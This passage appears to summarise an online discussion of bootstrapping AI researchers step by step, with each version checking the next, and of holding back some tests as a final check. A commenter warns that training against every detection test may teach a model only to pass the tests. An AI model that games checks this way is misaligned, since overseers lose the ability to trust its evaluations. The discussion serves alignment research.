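Clymer answered that developers could proceed in small steps. An AI that faithfully simulates three months of a top researcher's work could help build one that simulates six months, then a year, and eventually decades. Each version would look for errors in the next. Another commenter objected that several copies working for three months often can't replace one person thinking for six, because some work has to happen in order. Clymer, who had meant the scheme only as an illustration, agreed that it was probably far from the best one and expected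 developers to train agents mostly on generated tasks with real answers, with a little scalable oversight at the end. That training would again depend on agents' judgement carrying over to questions that nobody can grade.

One commenter in the discussion also recommended reserving some tests for accepting or rejecting a finished model. If developers train a model against every test that detects a problem, they may not know whether they have fixed the problem or taught the model to pass the tests. They could likewise train AI reviewers on some types of planted error and keep other types for the final test. Repeatedly using the final test to choose between models would still weaken it, but the commenter argued that training on it directly would weaken it much faster.
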